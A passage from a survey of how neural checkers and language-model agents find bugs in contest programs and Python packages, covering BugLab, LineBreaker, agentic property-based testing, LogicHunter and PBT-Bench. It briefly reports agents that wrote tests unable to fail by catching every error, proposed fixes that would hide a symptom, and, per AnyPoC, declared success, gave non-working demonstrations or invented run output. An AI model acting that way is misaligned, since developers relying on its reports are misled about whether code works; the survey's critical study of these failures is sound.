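The models also failed to repair many programs for which they had written good tests. When Bansal and colleagues counted only cases where a model had succeeded at every stage so far, the success rate fell most, by 21 percentage points, between writing a complete test and repairing the program. The next biggest drop, 15 points, came between writing a valid test and finding an input that reveals the bug.

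### Programs that pass every official test

VIBEPASS doesn't measure how well these models would do on programs that had passed all the official tests. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected such programs from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese contest website that lets users try to break accepted programs with their own inputs. Users have succeeded more than 2,000 times. The programs aren't limited to Python, and some fail because they are too slow.

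Every model the researchers tested found a working attack on fewer than half of a set of these programs when given one attempt per program. Repeated attempts raised the success rate above 90% but took much more computation. On a random sample of 100 programs, the researchers allowed up to 100 attempts per program for Gemini 3 Pro and up to 20,000 for GPT-OSS-120B. The newer GPT-5.5 found inputs that exposed the bugs in most of the faulty programs in Deng and colleagues' study, but those are different programs, so the results don't show how much models have improved.

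Xu and colleagues then tested 5,060 accepted programs in which nobody had found a fault. Given many attempts, GPT-OSS-120B found errors in more than 10% of them. The researchers had deliberately drawn more programs from problems with many past attacks, so the share among all accepted programs is probably lower. But if someone used this sample as the "correct" half of a test for checkers, a perfect checker would be scored as having a false-alarm rate of more than 10%.

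## Bugs in published Python packages

Code on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python packages, is much longer than contest programs and often lacks the exact specification that they come with. A reader often has to infer what a function should do from its name, its documentation and the code that calls it. Most of these functions are also correct, so even a fairly low false-alarm rate produces many false warnings. A 2021 experiment shows that a checker's score on inserted bugs can be a poor predictor of its performance on naturally occurring ones.

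### One network inserts bugs and another finds them

In *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021) trained BugLab, a bug checker, without using any real bugs. BugLab consists of two neural networks, much smaller than today's language models. The *selector* chooses an edit that puts a bug into a working function, and the *detector* has to find the edit and undo it.

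The edits belong to four classes:

- *Variable misuse* replaces one variable with another, so `if x >= k` might become `if total >= k`.
- *Argument swapping* exchanges two inputs of a function, so `range(low, high)` becomes `range(high, low)`.
- A *wrong operator* replaces the right one, as when `>=` becomes `>`.
- A *wrong literal* changes a fixed value, so `total = 0` becomes `total = 1`. BugLab changes only `True`, `False` and the whole numbers from −2 to 2.

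Training repeats three steps:

1. The selector picks five edits for each function, which gives five faulty copies. The original serves as an example of correct code.
2. The detector reads each version and assigns a probability to every possible repair and to "no bug". Training raises the probability of the right answer.
3. BugLab checks which of the five bugs the detector handled worst, and trains the selector to choose more bugs like it.

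The probability of a repair is the probability of its location times the probability of that edit at that location. If the detector gives 0.5 to the right location and 0.8 to the right edit there, the complete repair gets 0.4. If another bug's repair gets only 0.1, the selector learns to prefer that bug. In symbols, the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions,

max over selectors, min over detectors, of the detector's average loss,

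where the loss is high when the detector gives the right repair a low probability.

Some of the labels are wrong. The original functions come from published packages, so some of the "correct" examples have bugs. Some of the selector's edits also don't change what the function does.

### The same detector on real bugs

The researchers first tested BugLab on functions from 600 packages that it hadn't seen in training. Each function appeared once unchanged and nine times with a randomly inserted bug. To collect real bugs, they searched the histories of 285,000 packages for small corrections that matched one of the four bug classes, then filtered the results by hand. This gave them 2,374 bugs that developers had introduced and later fixed.

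The best version of BugLab gave the right answer on 70.3% of the first set, counting unchanged functions it correctly recognised. It located and repaired only 26.4% of the real bugs. Most of the difference comes from finding the bug. When given the bug's location, the detector chose the right repair for 84.5% of the inserted bugs and 72.0% of the real ones.

| Kind of bug | Share of the real bugs | Inserted bugs located | Real bugs located |
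|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | 54% | 85% | 35% |
| Wrong comparison operator | 17% | 84% | 34% |
| Swapped arguments | 12% | 85% | 33% |
| Wrong Boolean operator | 8% | 72% | 28% |
| Wrong literal | 4% | 72% | 22% |
| Other wrong binary operator | 3% | 83% | 27% |
| Wrong assignment operator | 2% | 96% | 20% |

The two sets contain these kinds of bugs in different proportions, but that doesn't explain the drop. If the inserted bugs matched the real ones in their mix of kinds, the detector would locate about 83% of them, compared with 33.5% of the real bugs.

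A likelier explanation is that the real bugs, unlike the random edits, had already been filtered. Allamanis and colleagues suspect that developers catch most mistakes of this kind when they first run their code, so only the less obvious ones reach a published package.

Replacing random edits with the learned selector's choices raised the success rate on real bugs slightly, from 21.2% to 24.2%, and hardly changed it on inserted bugs. But the selector's bugs weren't especially realistic. Nearly a quarter of them were swapped arguments, twice the share among real bugs.

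In the CriticGPT experiments, natural bugs were easier to detect than inserted ones because people had already noticed all the natural ones. How researchers select bugs seems to affect difficulty at least as much as who made the bugs.

### Nineteen bugs in 1,000 warnings

BugLab also had a high false-alarm rate. The best version flagged 46% of the unchanged functions in the first test set. In the second set, it flagged 67% of the functions that developers had already fixed.

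The researchers ran the detector on the 4,000 most downloaded packages and examined 1,000 of its warnings. Of these, 19 were real bugs and the other 98% were false alarms. The researchers reported 11 of the bugs, and maintainers had accepted fixes for six by publication. One function checked the type of its input `roomId` twice and never checked `title`, evidently because someone had copied a line and forgotten to change the name.

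Most of the false alarms concerned literals. For example, a program might retry a failed network request once or twice by default, and either number is fine. Other warnings proposed repairs that change nothing. Python's `find` returns −1 when it doesn't find the text and never returns anything lower, so replacing `<= -1` with `== -1` has no effect. Some warnings took the researchers a couple of minutes to dismiss, and that time adds up when 98 in 100 are wrong.

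The real bugs were mostly in tests, logging and error handling. Allamanis and colleagues think the same mistakes are as common in other code, but that developers notice and fix them sooner there. The bugs left for a checker to find in a published package are therefore mainly those that have caused little trouble so far.

### Wrong names in popular repositories

The `roomId` mistake is a *token-inconsistency bug*, the term *LineBreaker* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses for a name that is valid at that point in the program but is the wrong one. An earlier version of the work, *WitheredLeaf* (2024), used the term "entity-inconsistency bug".

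GPT-4 showed some ability to find these bugs, but it tended to focus on code that didn't contain any, and having it read whole repositories was expensive. The researchers therefore used smaller models trained on code to discard snippets unlikely to contain such a bug, leaving far fewer for GPT-4.

A made-up example shows why this can also reduce false alarms. Suppose 20 of 10,000 snippets are faulty, and a checker has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It finds 16 bugs and raises 499 false alarms, so 3% of its alarms are real. Suppose a filter first removes 95% of the correct snippets and four faulty ones. The same checker then finds about 13 of the 16 remaining bugs and raises 25 false alarms, so about a third of its alarms are real. The gain is smaller if the correct snippets that the filter keeps are also the ones the checker tends to flag.

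The researchers ran the system on 154 popular Python and C repositories and found 123 new flaws. In the 2024 version, they confirmed 74 of 314 reports on Python code, a precision of 23.6%. This is far higher than BugLab's 1.9%, but the two systems searched different code for different kinds of bug.

Many of the findings were minor. *WitheredLeaf* lists 93 in Python, evidently counted differently from the 74 confirmed reports, and classifies 48 of the 93 as "bad smells", meaning suspicious or poorly written code that may still work. The researchers submitted 69 fixes. Maintainers had merged 27 of them by the paper's 2024 version, and had confirmed or merged 41 by the 2025 version.

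### Stating a property and running it

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that reports a bug only after making the code fail, whereas BugLab only reads the code.

In *property-based testing*, a programmer writes down something that should hold for every valid input, and a program searches for an input that breaks it. Hypothesis, a Python library for this, generates the inputs and then tries to simplify any that fail. For the function that counts the elements of a list that are at least k, one property is that adding k to the list raises the count by one:

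```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()), st.integers())
def test_adding_k(xs, k):
    before = count_at_least(xs, k)
    assert count_at_least(xs + [k], k) == before + 1
```

This test fails on every input if the function has `>` in place of `>=`, a bug that ordinary random tests often miss. But the property covers only part of the specification. A function with `<=`, which counts the elements that are at most k, passes the test on every input, so a tester would need a second property to catch it.

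Choosing good properties takes time and knowledge of the code, and the researchers gave this job to a language model. Their agent is a long prompt for Claude Code and works in six steps:

1. Identify the target, which can be a function, a file or a larger module.
2. Read its code and documentation, and see how other code uses it.
3. Propose properties that the code or its documentation claims to have.
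4. Write tests for them in Hypothesis.
5. Run the tests. After a failure, check that the input is realistic and that the code really promises the property. After a pass, check that the test was meaningful.
6. Write a bug report with the failing input and a short script that reproduces the failure.

Checking tests that pass can reveal bugs. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Anthropic's account of the project, describes a run in which a test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. The agent noticed, removed the wrapper and found a bug.

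### What the agent found in 100 packages

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, on 933 modules from 100 packages. They chose 15 packages from Python's standard library and 15 well-known others, and drew 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent wrote 984 bug reports.

Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 reports. They judged 56% valid, with a 95% interval of 42% to 70%, and 32% both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers.

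The share of valid reports among all 984 is probably lower than 56%, because the researchers drew their sample from the 80% that Opus 4.1 had scored highest. If none of the bottom fifth were valid, the overall share would be about 45%. The agent cost $5.56 per report, which the researchers calculate as $9.93 per valid bug. If only 45% of reports were valid, the cost per valid bug would be about $12.40.

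The reviewers also found validity hard to judge. Their agreement before discussion was 0.31 (kappa), compared with 0.932 for the annotators of Python650, who had more exact specifications.

Opus 4.1 then ranked the reports with a more detailed scoring guide. Of the 21 that got full marks, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting. A developer who reads only the top of the list would see few false alarms but miss most of the bugs.

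The researchers sent five bugs to maintainers, who merged fixes for three. At the time of the paper, a fourth fix was awaiting an answer, and the maintainers of the fifth package said that it behaved as intended. One of the merged fixes was for a function in a package of tools for Amazon's cloud service. It should split a dictionary into chunks of a given size, and with shorter names it amounts to this:

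```python
def slice_dictionary(data, size):
    for _ in range(0, len(data), size):
        yield {key: data[key] for key in islice(data, size)}
```

Each pass through the loop starts again from the beginning of the dictionary. For `{'a': 1, 'b': 2, 'c': 3}` and a chunk size of 2, the function produces `{'a': 1, 'b': 2}` twice and loses `c`. The agent tested the property that merging the chunks should give back the original dictionary.

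Any dictionary bigger than one chunk reveals this bug. Ordinary inputs also reveal two of the others. One function gave every list the same hash value (a short code that should normally differ between inputs), and another left the closing parenthesis off every colour it produced. These bugs survived in published packages even though almost any test of the right property would have exposed them.

The bug in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, was harder to trigger. Its `wald` function draws random numbers that should always be positive, but it sometimes returned negative ones when the mean was 100 million or more. The calculation subtracted nearly equal numbers and lost most of their precision. The agent proved that there was a bug, but it suggested replacing negative results with zero or drawing again, which would have hidden the symptom. The researchers rewrote the calculation instead.

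### Properties that nobody promised

Running the code removes several kinds of false alarm. A bug report can't produce a failing test if its proposed repair is equivalent to the original code, like BugLab's `<= -1`, or if the model imagined the crash it describes. But a failing test shows only that the program and the property being tested conflict, and most packages have no accepted solution that could be used to determine which one is wrong.

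The rejected report concerned `easter` in python-dateutil, a package for working with dates. The agent assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday, but the function returned 19 April 2480, which is a Friday according to Python. The agent had requested the date in the older Julian calendar, while Python calculates weekdays in the modern Gregorian one. The calendars are 16 days apart in 2480, so 19 April in the Julian calendar is 5 May in the Gregorian, which is a Sunday. The agent also reported the function's answer for Orthodox Easter that year, 5 May, as a bug.

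In another case, the agent tested `LookupDict`, a class in the requests package. It has a dictionary-like name and is built on Python's dictionary type, but it doesn't behave like a dictionary, and a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it wasn't supposed to. Although the agent had instructions not to invent properties, Maaz and colleagues list unclear intent as one of the method's two main limitations.

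A test can also be broken. The Easter test in the agent's report catches every exception, including the one Python raises when an assertion fails, so it can never fail. A separate script in the report does produce the Friday date. Anyone who relies on such a report should run the code in it first.

Anthropic's later review process was much stricter. Three paid experts reviewed each high-priority bug, for an average of an hour per bug, and the researchers discarded any bug that at least one expert doubted. The researchers then checked the remaining bugs themselves before reporting them. The search costs about $5 per report, so the checking almost certainly costs more.

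### Newer systems that run the code

Bugs in Python packages for building AI agents are hard to detect because a faulty function often returns a plausible result instead of crashing. In *LogicHunter*, Long, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested three such packages: LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI. Their system collects the declared types of each function's inputs and examples of real use, writes unusual but valid tests, and adds checks on what the result should be. When a test looks suspicious, a language model can look up the documentation, read the source code and run further experiments before deciding whether the test reveals a bug.

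The system found 40 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 30 and fixed 26. Its judge had a precision of 91%, compared with 29% for the best judge given only a fixed set of information. This is good evidence that letting a judge investigate a failure reduces false alarms, though the figures apply to suspicious test results, not arbitrary functions.

Maintainers also seem to accept most of the reports that researchers choose to send them. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) covers deep-learning libraries, databases, compilers and other systems, not all in Python. Developers confirmed 109 of 180 reports, rejected three and had not yet answered the other 68. Of the confirmed reports, 65 described new bugs and 44 duplicated earlier reports. The low rejection rate doesn't measure how often the model raises false alarms, because a language-model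 agent had already discarded the findings it considered false.

This kind of filtering is still necessary. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes a validation step that evaluates whether the generated check makes sense, assuming the library is correct. *AnyPoC* (2026), which deals with large systems such as Firefox, found that ordinary agents are unreliable at confirming bug reports. They tend to declare success, and may supply a demonstration that doesn't work or invent the output of a run. The AnyPoC system rejected 9.7 times as many false reports as leading programming agents, and found 121 new bugs among more than 2,000 candidate reports.

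These searches measure how many reports are right. They can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many bugs the packages contain. *PBT-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting bugs into 40 real Python libraries. A language model proposed the bugs, people reviewed them, and the researchers kept those that the library's own tests missed. The best agent found 83%, and Claude Opus 4.8 did no better. Different models missed different bugs, so the original combinations of model and prompt together reliably found 99.5%.

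The same agent would probably find fewer than 83% of the natural bugs in those libraries. BugLab's success rate fell from 70% on inserted bugs to 26% on real ones. A current model that reads documentation and runs code may lose much less, but PBT-Bench has no natural bugs to test this on. Researchers could collect some from the libraries' own histories, as Allamanis and colleagues did, provided that the fixes are too recent to be in the model's training data.
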